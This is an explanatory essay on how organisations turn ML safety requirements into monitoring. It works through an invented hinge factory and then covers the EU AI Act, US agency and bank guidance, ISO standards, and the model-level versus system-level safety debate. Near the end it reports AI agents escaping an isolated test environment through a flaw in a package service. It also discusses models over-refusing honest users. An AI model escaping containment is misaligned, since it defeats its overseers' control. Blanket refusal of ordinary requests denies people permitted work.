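# How organisations turn machine learning safety requirements into operational monitoring

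## From a safety requirement to a running monitor

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from example data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Organisations use models to read medical scans, steer vehicles, screen loan applications and answer customers' questions. Where a wrong output could hurt somebody, the organisation has usually committed to a safety standard required by law, a customer or its own policy. Monitoring shows whether the system still meets that standard once people depend on it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines post-deployment monitoring as any measurement of an AI system after it has gone into at least partial use, and sorts it into six categories.

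A monitor compares one number with another, so an organisation has to make a series of decisions to turn the written commitment into numbers, and it can miss any of them.

### The chain in an invented factory

Suppose a factory casts 10,000 aluminium hinges a day for stepladders, and about 20 of them come out cracked. A camera photographs every hinge, and a model scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for how likely the hinge is to be cracked. The line pushes every hinge that scores above 0.5 into a bin for an inspector to check. The rest go to the ladder maker, who tests each finished ladder under a heavy load three weeks later. The test breaks nine in ten of the cracked hinges that reach it.

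| Link | In the hinge factory | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Somebody stands on a ladder with a cracked hinge | Engineers improve overall accuracy without knowing which errors matter |
| System safety requirement | At most 1 cracked hinge per 100,000 reaches a customer | Nobody can say how safe is safe enough |
| ML safety requirement | The model flags at least 95% of cracked hinges | Testers have nothing to test the model against |
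| Metric | Hinges that break in the load test each week | The model passes on release day and nobody looks again |
| Alert threshold | 10 breakages in a week | Each person who reads the chart draws a different conclusion |
| Monitor | A program that counts the breakages and compares the total with 10 | The count depends on somebody remembering to do it |
| Alert | A message to the quality engineer's phone | The total passes 10 in a log file that nobody opens |
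| Named person | The quality engineer on duty, who has authority to stop the line | Six people get the message and each assumes that another has it |
| Response | Stop shipping, inspect recent stock by hand, find the cause | The engineer knows, and cracked hinges keep leaving |

*Safety* (2024), a textbook chapter by Christian Kästner, defines a hazard as a condition of the system in which an accident can happen. A cracked hinge on a ladder is a hazard even though most people who climb the ladder come down unharmed. The system safety requirement states what the whole product, including its users and surroundings, must or must not do to avoid harm. The ML safety requirement is the part of it that the machine-learned component has to meet, stated in a testable form.

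*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), a method from the University of York, works through that last step for a self-driving car. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detection component must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. For the model, this means that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole person. In other example requirements, the model must detect that a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and must perform equally well across the expected range of lighting and for any pose.

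It is hard to avoid translating a safety requirement into requirements on the rectangles a model draws, because one generally can't measure risk in a model directly. One can only count things like missed detections, and the count has to take into account how hazardous each error is. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, although a plain accuracy score treats the two errors alike.

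In the factory, engineers can calculate what the safety requirement means for the model. Every 100,000 hinges include about 200 cracked ones. A model that flags 95% of them misses 10, the load test breaks 9 of those, and one reaches a customer. Without the load test, the model would have to flag 99.5% to achieve the same result. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to take account of such redundancy, and of any human fallback, when they set the model's performance requirements. The calculation above relies on the assumption that the load test works as well on the cracks the model misses as on the others. If hairline cracks tend to escape both checks, more cracked hinges will reach customers. Assumptions like this belong in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

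Somebody then has to pick the threshold. With the model at 95%, four or five hinges break in the load test in a normal five-day week. If the model slips to 90%, about nine break. Assuming breakages occur at random, a threshold of 10 gives roughly one false alarm a year but catches the slip in the first week only about four times in ten. A threshold of 7 catches it about eight times in ten but gives eight or nine false alarms a year. A factory with forty such metrics would then get more than one false alarm every working day, and its engineers would probably stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

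Statistical methods can estimate how often a monitor will raise a false alarm or miss a real decline, but the organisation has to decide how to balance the two errors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) expresses that decision as a single number, τ, the largest drop in performance that the organisation will accept. If M₀ is the model's performance before release and M₁ its performance now, the monitor tests the hypothesis that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ and raises an alarm when the data reject it. In digital health, the choice of τ has to be based on a judgement about what matters clinically.

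Engineers of self-driving vehicles use the term "safety performance indicator", which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes as a metric with a threshold, tied to one particular claim in the safety case. When the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A claim can also be false when the threshold hasn't been crossed. If a customer's ladder collapses in a month without alarms, the collapse is evidence of a problem with the factory's indicators as well as its hinges. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to raise confidence in a claim as periods without alarms accumulate, which a plain true-or-false reading of the indicator doesn't allow.

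Ratiu and colleagues also separate lagging indicators, which record past harm or failures, from leading ones, which give warning beforehand. Load-test breakages are a lagging indicator because they appear three weeks after the model's failures, whereas a count of badly lit photographs would be a leading one. The paper's scheme includes analysis, responsibilities and responses, ranging from lowering a vehicle's speed to grounding the whole fleet. These parts are easy to leave for later. A participant at one of the NIST workshops asked "who can act on it?" about whatever monitoring might find.

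*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) argues that engineers need to specify monitors at design time, because otherwise nobody can trace a monitor back to the safety requirement it serves.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Before release, the factory tests the model on 2,000 photographs of cracked hinges that it kept out of the training data. The model flags 1,930 of them, or 96.5%, which is a pass. The result holds for those photographs and for hinges like them.

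Data drift is a change in the inputs compared with the training data, such as when a lamp above the belt ages or a new supplier's alloy comes out shinier. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the correct answer. For example, if the ladder maker switches to a thinner bracket, a one-millimetre crack that used to be harmless no longer is, even though the photographs look the same as before.

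Dolin and colleagues define both strictly. In covariate shift, the pure form of data drift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the probability that each answer y is correct given the input x, stays the same. In pure concept drift, p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same, so a monitor that only compares today's inputs with last year's cannot detect it. Dolin and colleagues add a third kind, label shift, in which the mix of correct answers changes, as when flu season brings more flu patients.

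Testing can also miss rare cases. A casting fault that occurs once in a million hinges will probably be absent from a test set of 2,000, but at 10,000 hinges a day it will occur about once every hundred working days. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, and nobody has evidence about how the model will handle it.

Some models also give different outputs for the same input. An image classifier normally gives the same photograph the same score every time. But if the factory added a chatbot to write inspection notes, it could describe a photograph correctly one day and invent a defect in it the next. Rao and colleagues list this variability and the variety of real use among the reasons why tests in a controlled setting are not enough.

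All this matters more because production often lacks ground truth, the correct answer used to score a prediction, so the factory may not find out promptly when the model is wrong. Dolin and colleagues describe ground truth as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The hinge factory also learns about false alarms sooner than missed cracks. The inspector sees within the hour that the model has flagged a sound hinge, but if the model passes a cracked one, the factory may not find out until the load test three weeks later, may hear of it from a customer, or may never find out.

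The factory can get some ground truth by having an inspector check 200 randomly chosen unflagged hinges a day. If the model catches 95% of cracks, only one of the nearly 10,000 unflagged hinges each day is cracked, so the inspector finds one about every fifty days. Even if the model missed half of all cracks, the inspector would need about five days on average to find the first. An overall rate can also mask failures in a subgroup, as Dolin and colleagues warn for groups of patients. If one hinge in twenty is a smaller type and the model starts missing half the cracks in those, the overall detection rate only falls from 95% to about 93%.

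### Watching without the right answer

So most monitoring relies on proxy measures. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, catalogues the main ones. Each has a weakness that the factory example can illustrate.

The inputs are the easiest thing to monitor. A program can compare the brightness and contrast of today's photographs with those of the training set. This will catch the ageing lamp but miss the thinner bracket. It will also raise an alarm when somebody repaints the conveyor belt, even though the model still works well. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) observes that most research on shifts detects them without assessing their effect on performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes an algorithm, D3M, meant to respond only to harmful shifts, arguing that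 earlier methods raise false alarms on harmless ones.

Teams can also monitor the model's confidence. If more scores fall near 0.5, the model is probably having trouble. But a hairline crack that scores 0.02 is a confident mistake, and a confidence monitor will treat that score as a sign that the model is working well. Some teams run a second model and look for disagreements, but this fails when both models learned from the same photographs to overlook the same crack.

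A large rise in missed cracks would be hard to detect from the mix of the model's outputs. On a normal day the model flags about 120 hinges, of which about 100 are sound. If it went from catching 19 of the day's 20 cracks to catching 10, the number of flagged hinges would drop to about 111, but random variation alone moves the daily count by about 11 either way.

Complaints are valuable because they come from people who have encountered the fault, but for a ladder that also means they come late. They are also patchy, since some customers throw a wobbly ladder away without telling anyone, and participants in the NIST workshops expected automated requests for feedback to reach mostly unhappy users.

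### Stopping one prediction and finding a trend

A runtime monitor checks individual inputs or outputs as they occur and can reject them before they take effect. In the factory, it might check each photograph and send the hinge to the inspector, whatever the model's score, if the picture is too dark or the hinge lies at an odd angle. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector assured only for daylight. The car measures the light and hands control back to the driver when the light falls below a set level. Daylight is part of the system's operational design domain, the conditions (such as road type, speed and weather) for which engineers have designed and assured it. Because a runtime monitor changes what the system does, *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) scores the model and its monitor as a pair.

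Monitoring over time uses totals, such as the weekly count of breakages. It can't stop individual hinges from leaving the factory. Because of the load test's delay and the week of counting, some 200,000 hinges have left between the start of the trouble and the count going over 10. But it can reveal a gradual fall from 95% to 90%, which checks on single photographs would miss if every photograph looked ordinary.

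Swapping the two jobs causes problems. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), on the validation of AI agents, recommends using thresholds on rates to trigger escalation and renewed validation, and advises against using such a threshold as the sole trigger for blocking an action. It adds that an out-of-distribution input is not itself a safety violation. A runtime monitor that rejects every unfamiliar hinge will send the inspector many sound ones.

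### Model level and system level

Model-level evidence is about the trained model alone: its training, its test scores and, for a chatbot, its refusals of dangerous requests. System-level evidence is about the model together with the software, people, permissions and procedures around it.

A model can meet its ML safety requirement while the factory exceeds its limit on cracked hinges reaching customers. Suppose a mould wears out and the factory casts 60 cracked hinges a day instead of 20. The model still flags 95% of them, as required, but three cracked hinges per 100,000 now reach customers, which is three times the limit. The factory can also stay within its limit when the model falls short of its requirement. At the original 20 cracked hinges a day, a model that caught only half of them would be enough if a second, independent load test caught 95% of the rest. Kästner concludes more generally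 that safety is a property of systems and that engineers should treat every model as an unreliable component.

The hinge factory is invented, so every row of its table has an entry. For real organisations, we need evidence on how they turn a hazard into a number with a threshold, and how often they get as far as having a person who responds, instead of stopping at a policy or a dashboard. We also need evidence on whether safety is better assured in the model or in the whole system around it.

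## What laws, standards and company policies ask for

The hinge factory chose its own metric, threshold and engineer to call. A law, standard or company policy could make some of those choices in advance by specifying what to measure, what threshold to use, how often to check, who is responsible and what that person must do. Most of the documents that apply to AI require monitoring but let the organisation set the threshold.

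### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or a safety component in a medical device. Article 72, in Chapter IX, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2, which covers matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the technical documentation.

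Article 72 contains no metric, threshold or interval. It originally required the European Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, with a list of elements every plan had to include. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, removed that requirement in July 2026. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

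The Omnibus also postponed some of the rules for high-risk systems. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which determine which systems are high-risk and what they must achieve, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which kept its original date. The law firm White & Case also reads the postponement as limited to Chapter III in its briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). On paper, the duty to monitor therefore began in August 2026, over a year before the requirements that providers have to monitor against.

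The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems probably bind hardly anybody yet. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption seems to cover every system on sale today, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider can also keep selling new units of an exempt system as long as the design stays the same. It isn't obvious whether retraining on newer data counts as a significant design change. If it does, providers have a reason not to retrain ageing models.

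Article 72 does not apply to some products. The EU puts AI requirements for cars and aircraft into each sector's own rules, and the Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died and 2 days if it has disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. Because the deadlines run from when the provider learns of the incident, a provider that monitors poorly can find out late and still report on time.

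### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, sets minimum practices for their use of "high-impact" AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems and have people review them periodically, "where feasible". They must design the monitoring to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system, and changes to its context or data. These requirements cover both data drift and concept drift, but each agency must choose how to measure them.

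OMB is more specific than the EU about who is responsible and what happens when an agency doesn't comply. A reviewer who took no part in the development comments on an impact assessment, and an official then signs to accept the risk. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow the required practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. A decline in the model's performance doesn't by itself trigger this requirement. Agencies instead need a plan to discontinue AI that is not "performing at an appropriate level", and each agency decides what level is appropriate.

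Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can issue a written waiver for a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

The memorandum applies to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole information system that contains them. But agencies still have to take system-level measures by training the operators, providing a fail-safe where practicable and offering appeals where appropriate.

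### US banks

Banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating whether a borrower will repay. The guidance on these models concerns financial risk more than physical safety, but it describes monitoring in detail. Regulators have recently loosened this guidance.

The older text is OCC (2011), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency that the Federal Reserve also issued as SR 11-7. Under this guidance, banks should review each model at least once a year, compare its forecasts with what happened and have procedures for responding to problems. During validation, they can set thresholds for acceptable error based on how outcomes are spread around the predicted values, and they should redevelop a model whose results consistently fall outside those thresholds. Another metric in the guidance, which many organisations could collect easily, is overrides, or cases in which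 staff ignore, alter or reverse the model's output. If loan officers often overrule a credit model and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs revision.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced that text in April 2026. Banks still compare outputs with outcomes and apply their own thresholds, but the section on monitoring sets no annual minimum and does not mention overrides. A model that no longer performs as expected "may warrant" adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's policy. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

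The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also left out generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG (2026), a consultancy, the agencies plan to request information on AI models, including these two kinds. Until they issue something further, a bank that uses a chatbot must choose its own controls.

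### Why car standards give failure rates for hardware only

Car makers have numerical failure targets, but only for hardware. ISO 26262, the main international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, classifies hazards by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. In the strictest class, the target is for random hardware failures to violate a safety goal less than once per 100 million hours of operation (10⁻⁸ per hour).

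A failure rate makes sense for hardware because parts wear out and break at random, and engineers can run thousands of identical chips and count how many fail. Conventional software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is there from the start and causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, so running a thousand copies under those conditions reveals no more than running one. ISO 26262 therefore prescribes a process for software. Developers trace requirements to code, follow coding rules, review each other's work and test to a set standard of coverage, with stricter methods for more dangerous functions.

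Neither a failure rate nor the usual process for software suits a learned component. A pedestrian detector can have flawless code and still fail on some share of images. That share depends on the weather and the road as well as on the model, so it is not a failure rate of the model alone. The software process involves tracing requirements to lines of code, which nobody can do when the behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to specify formally that an image contains a car. The training data serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete. Developers therefore have to rely on testing, and the report says techniques such as runtime monitoring are likely to become more important.

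Applying the hardware figure to the detector wouldn't solve the problem. A detector that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If every error were dangerous, it could make only one error in about 3.6 trillion images to meet that figure. Hawkins and colleagues used an accuracy of 0.93 as an example requirement. The rest of the system has to make up the difference, for instance by combining successive images and data from other sensors. How much this helps depends on how often errors occur in all of them at once.

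A manufacturer couldn't demonstrate by driving that failures occur less than once in 100 million hours. To be 95% confident, it would need about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night.

Two newer documents deal with this gap. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene in low sun. The manufacturer has to define how much remaining risk is acceptable, look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, and keep looking once the cars are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 as a specification and not yet a full standard, covers AI components, from the safety requirements for a model to measures during operation. Neither document sets a failure rate for a learned component, so the manufacturer picks one and argues in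 its safety case that it is low enough.

The monitor also needs a numerical requirement. The National Academies describe a driver assistance system that uses computer vision to check for fog, so that it doesn't operate outside its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for). If that check relies on machine learning, it will also make errors, some of which could be dangerous.

### The frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic

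OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose models, have published safety frameworks aimed mainly at catastrophic risks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm partly in numbers, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it describes in words the capability levels at which OpenAI must add safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides.

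Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also describes its capability thresholds in words. Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed one mostly by testing the model, whereas an alert threshold applies to what the system does in use. A company can change its own policy, as Anthropic did in version 3.0, of February 2026, when it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

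### The documents compared

| Document | What to measure | Threshold | Frequency | Responsible person | Duty to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | "Performance"; the provider chooses the metric | None | Throughout the lifetime, with no interval | The provider as a company | Identify any need for corrective action |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents | A legal definition of harm | Each incident, within 2 to 15 days | The provider as a company | Report, investigate and correct |
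| OMB | Adverse impacts on performance and security | An "appropriate level", which the agency defines | Periodic; the agency sets the interval | The official who signs for the risk | Mitigate; stop uses that break the minimum practices |
| OCC, 2011 | Outcomes against forecasts; overrides | The bank sets it | Review at least once a year | The bank assigns roles | Redevelop a model that stays outside the acceptable range |
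| Federal Reserve, 2026 | Outcomes against forecasts | The bank sets it | The bank sets it | The bank assigns roles | Consider changes; not enforceable in itself |
| ISO 26262, hardware | Random failures per hour | Below 10⁻⁸ in the strictest class | Calculated during design | The manufacturer assigns roles | Meet the target or justify the design before release |
| ISO 26262, software | Whether developers followed the process | No failure rate | At each stage of development | The manufacturer assigns roles | Correct faults before release |
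| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Hazardous behaviour, including behaviour without a fault | The manufacturer sets it | The manufacturer sets it | The manufacturer assigns roles | Assess and reduce risks that appear in use |
| OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks | Dangerous capabilities of the model | Described in words | Mainly around new models | Company leadership | Add safeguards, under a policy the company can revise |

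Only the hardware row has a numerical limit on how often something may fail, and that limit applies to the parts whose behaviour engineers understand best.

### From one clause to a working monitor

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants for employers. Article 72(2) requires it to collect relevant data on performance and evaluate continuous compliance. Before any program can raise an alarm, the company still has to decide:

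1. **What performance means.** It could be the share of rejected applicants who were in fact suitable, agreement with human recruiters, or the difference in results between ethnic groups.
2. **Where the ground truth comes from.** Employers rarely interview people whom the software has ranked at the bottom, so nobody learns which of them were suitable. The company could ask employers to interview some rejected applicants chosen at random.
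3. **Who supplies the data.** Under the EU AI Act, relevant data "may be provided by deployers", the organisations that use the system. The company will probably have to negotiate for them in its contracts.
4. **Whether it can hold the data.** To compare ethnic groups, it needs sensitive personal information. The European Union added an article in 2026 that permits this for detecting bias, but only if other data would not do, and the company must delete the information once it has corrected the bias.
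5. **How large a change matters.** If 10% of rejected applicants were suitable when the product was released, the company might decide that 15% is too many.
6. **How many errors the monitor may make.** It might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a rise to 15%.
7. **Who gets the alarm.** A data scientist may understand it best but have no authority to withdraw the product.
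8. **What happens next.** The company could warn employers, go back to an older version or switch off the ranking while it investigates.

With those numbers, the company needs about 250 interviews with rejected applicants. If its customers together conduct 20 a week, that takes about three months. For an ethnic group that makes up a tenth of the rejected applicants, the same test takes more than two years. The company can pay for more interviews, accept more false alarms or detect only larger changes. Article 72 requires monitoring "proportionate" to the technology and its risks, so the company could probably defend any of these choices.

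It could also send employers a satisfaction questionnaire every three months and file the answers. That would be a systematic way to collect, document and analyse data. A regulator could reply that satisfied employers are poor evidence of compliance, because employers don't know whom they should have interviewed. I expect the regulator would win that argument, but the text contains no metric or threshold it could cite.

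### Should the wording be this open?

The main argument for open wording is that uses of AI differ too much to share a metric. For example, the share of suitable applicants rejected has no equivalent in a system that controls a power grid. The European Union made a similar argument for dropping the binding template, saying that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The Federal Reserve likewise argues that practices that suit one bank may be ineffective at another with a different risk profile.

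A fixed legal threshold can also apply to the wrong measure. If the law had required every hinge inspection model to catch 95% of cracks, the factory with the worn mould would have complied, while the safer factory, which had a weaker model but a second load test, would not have.

The science may also not be ready. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and common terminology for monitoring as "nascent". Their open questions include who should monitor, what to monitor and how often. A metric written into law in 2026 could be out of date before the law applies.

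The argument against open wording is that an organisation can comply without measuring anything useful. It can write a plan, appoint a committee and produce a dashboard on which no result ever counts as a failure. A regulator can then enforce little except the existence of the documents. An organisation that picks its own threshold also has a reason to set it where alarms are rare, because it pays for the investigations that follow them. Practitioners don't seem to want open wording either, since those Rao and colleagues consulted repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods.

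The two arguments are partly compatible. The variety of uses is a good reason for regulators not to choose the number themselves, but each organisation should still have one. A law could require each provider to write down, before release, its own metric, threshold, interval and responsible person, and what that person will do when the metric crosses the threshold. The regulator could then check whether the provider followed its plan and challenge a threshold that looked too lenient. The Commission could include those entries in the template it must publish by September 2027, although providers would be free to ignore them.

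## The argument over model-level and system-level safety

A company that has chosen its own metric and threshold still has to decide where to spend its effort: on the model or on everything around it. People who answer that "safety is a property of the system" can mean any of these:

- The word "safe" only has a meaning for a system in a particular context.
- Protective measures work better outside the model than inside it.
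- Anyone who wants evidence of safety should collect it on the whole system.

One can accept one of these and reject the others. In the hinge factory, the acceptable number of cracked hinges depends on the ladders and the people who climb them, so the model's score alone isn't enough to determine whether the factory is safe. But improving the model might still be the best way to protect those people.

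### Narayanan and Kapoor on phishing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for system-level safety in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), a much-discussed essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster uses an email to lure people into opening a malicious web page or attachment. The email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a document. That text is harmless on its own, since the malicious content is in the page or attachment, which the fraudster doesn't need to show to the language model that writes the email.

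A fraudster and an honest office manager can send the model exactly the same request. The model cannot tell them apart, so it can only refuse the fraudster by refusing the manager too. If one such request in 1,000 came from a fraudster, the model would turn away 999 honest people to stop one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the defence belongs where attackers use the model's output. Email providers already scan messages and blacklist malicious addresses, and these defences work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

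The argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks may be fixable, but a model that never broke a rule would still write the email. They make the same argument about biological weapons, where most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology, and about disinformation, where an attacker can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

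The essay is mainly about misuse, including students cheating on homework. It claims that the argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents and biased outputs, but it doesn't analyse those cases in full. This limits how far the essay applies to a hinge inspection model or a pedestrian detector. A model that writes a phishing email lacks the information it would need to refuse. But when a hinge model misses a crack, the crack is usually visible in the photograph it was given, so better training can reduce such errors.

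Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally listed sexual images of adults who haven't consented as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether somebody has consented. Many developers therefore make their models refuse all nudity, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is worthwhile. So a model can sometimes prevent a misuse it can't detect by refusing every request that might lead to it. Whether that is sensible depends on how much honest users lose, which is little when a model refuses to make nude images but a great deal when it refuses to write emails.

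### Judging an account instead of a request

A company that hosts a model can also look for misuse after it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than building safety into the model, because analysts may have hundreds of requests from one account to examine and a real attack to compare them with.

A hypothetical example shows how much it helps to assess many requests together. Suppose 2% of an honest user's requests look suspicious and 10% of a fraudster's do. A filter that blocks each suspicious request stops only 10% of the fraudster's requests, and it also blocks 2% of the honest user's. Over 200 requests, an honest user makes about 4 suspicious ones and a fraudster about 20. If the company investigates every account with 12 or more, it catches about 98% of fraudsters and investigates fewer than one in 1,000 honest users.

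This assumes that suspicious requests occur independently and that the fraudster keeps the same account. A fraudster who opens a new account after every 20 requests would almost never reach 12. Even one who is caught may have sent most of the emails by then. Reviewing accounts is therefore more useful against somebody who needs the model for months than against somebody who needs one dangerous answer. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that developers disclosed too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

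### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some protective measures make sense at the model level, and others at the level of the system or its context. He thinks choosing between the two levels takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse isn't useless, and that defences against misuse must "primarily" sit outside the model. O'Keefe is talking about where to put protective measures, and could agree that safety depends on context without changing his conclusion. They still disagree about how often the model is the right place for these measures, and I don't think a general principle can settle that.

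### Does "safe" need a context?

In his chapter *Safety*, Kästner makes the strongest version of the claim about definition. He argues that neither software nor a model can be unsafe by itself, because harm is possible only when the software moves something in the world or a person acts on what it displays.

David Manheim compares testing language models with the way engineers test parts. A metal rod is rated for a certain load, at certain temperatures, for a certain time, so testers can check whether it passes for a given use. Language models have no comparable specification, so when testers report that a model resisted their attacks, nobody can say what standard it has met. Manheim concludes that a developer who releases a model without stating its safe uses, and without checking it against a relevant standard, has released an unsafe model.

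One objection is that a rod is just as strong whether or not anybody has written a standard for it. That seems right to me, so a model that might turn out to be harmless is more accurately called "not shown to be safe" than "unsafe". But most of Manheim's point still holds, because calling a rod safe means claiming that it is strong enough, and that claim requires a number for how strong it has to be.

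General-purpose models make this harder. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, points out in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025) that these models have no defined operational design domain except in narrow applications. If safety only has meaning in a context, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't call it safe or unsafe as a whole. The developer can still make some claims that hold across many contexts. For example, a model that hasn't learned how to culture a dangerous virus can't explain it from memory in any product. But that claim may no longer be enough if a deployer connects the model to a search engine or trains it further.

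### The fuse in the toaster

The standard engineering example in favour of protection outside the model is a smart toaster, used by Kästner and Vasilescu (2025) in *Machine Learning in Production*, a course at Carnegie Mellon University. A model decides how long to toast the bread, and the maker wants to be sure that the toaster never starts a fire. Engineers could train the model to keep toasting times short and give it readings from a heat sensor, but they would struggle to guarantee that this would prevent fires. They could instead cap the time in ordinary code, or fit a thermal fuse, which cuts the current when it gets too hot. The fuse works whatever the model decides, even if all the software crashes.

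Engineers can also test the fuse without knowing anything about the model. The result remains valid after they retrain the model, whereas they have to repeat tests of the model itself for each new version.

Making a component more reliable can increase the harm when it fails. *Safety* borrows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high makes the tank safer even if its walls are thin.

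The fuse has advantages that many AI systems lack. A cheap part can detect overheating by measuring temperature, without relying on the model, and a toaster is safe once it is off. Phishing emails have no comparable physical signal to measure. A car on a motorway can't be made safe at once by switching it off, and the only way to check whether its detector has missed a pedestrian is with another detector. Kästner notes in *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the textbook, that wrong predictions are usually hard to detect directly, since otherwise the system might not need the model. He suggests watching for consequences instead. For example, a driverless train can brake when a motion sensor shows it leaning dangerously in a curve, regardless of the speed set by the model.

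Where no such signal exists, the monitor is often another model, which may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. At least one practising engineer has objected to any shift of responsibility for safety from the model to a monitor.

AI agents sometimes look for ways round a safety barrier. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a flaw in the service that installed software packages for them. Kästner wrote in 2024 that AI systems finding loopholes in their goals were not usually a serious safety concern for the kinds of product in his textbook. That is reasonable for a toaster or an email assistant, but with a capable agent, the strength of the barrier depends partly on whether the model is trying to get through it, so safety work on the model also protects the barrier.

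For simpler components, the choice is largely about cost. The National Academies describe the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. If the hinge factory's two checks fail independently, it can halve the number of cracked hinges that reach customers by raising either the model's detection rate from 95% to 97.5% or the load test's from 90% to 95%. It should buy the cheaper improvement. However, the National Academies don't think that surrounding measures excuse a poor model. They find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, and call for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions in which they operate.

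### One model in thousands of products

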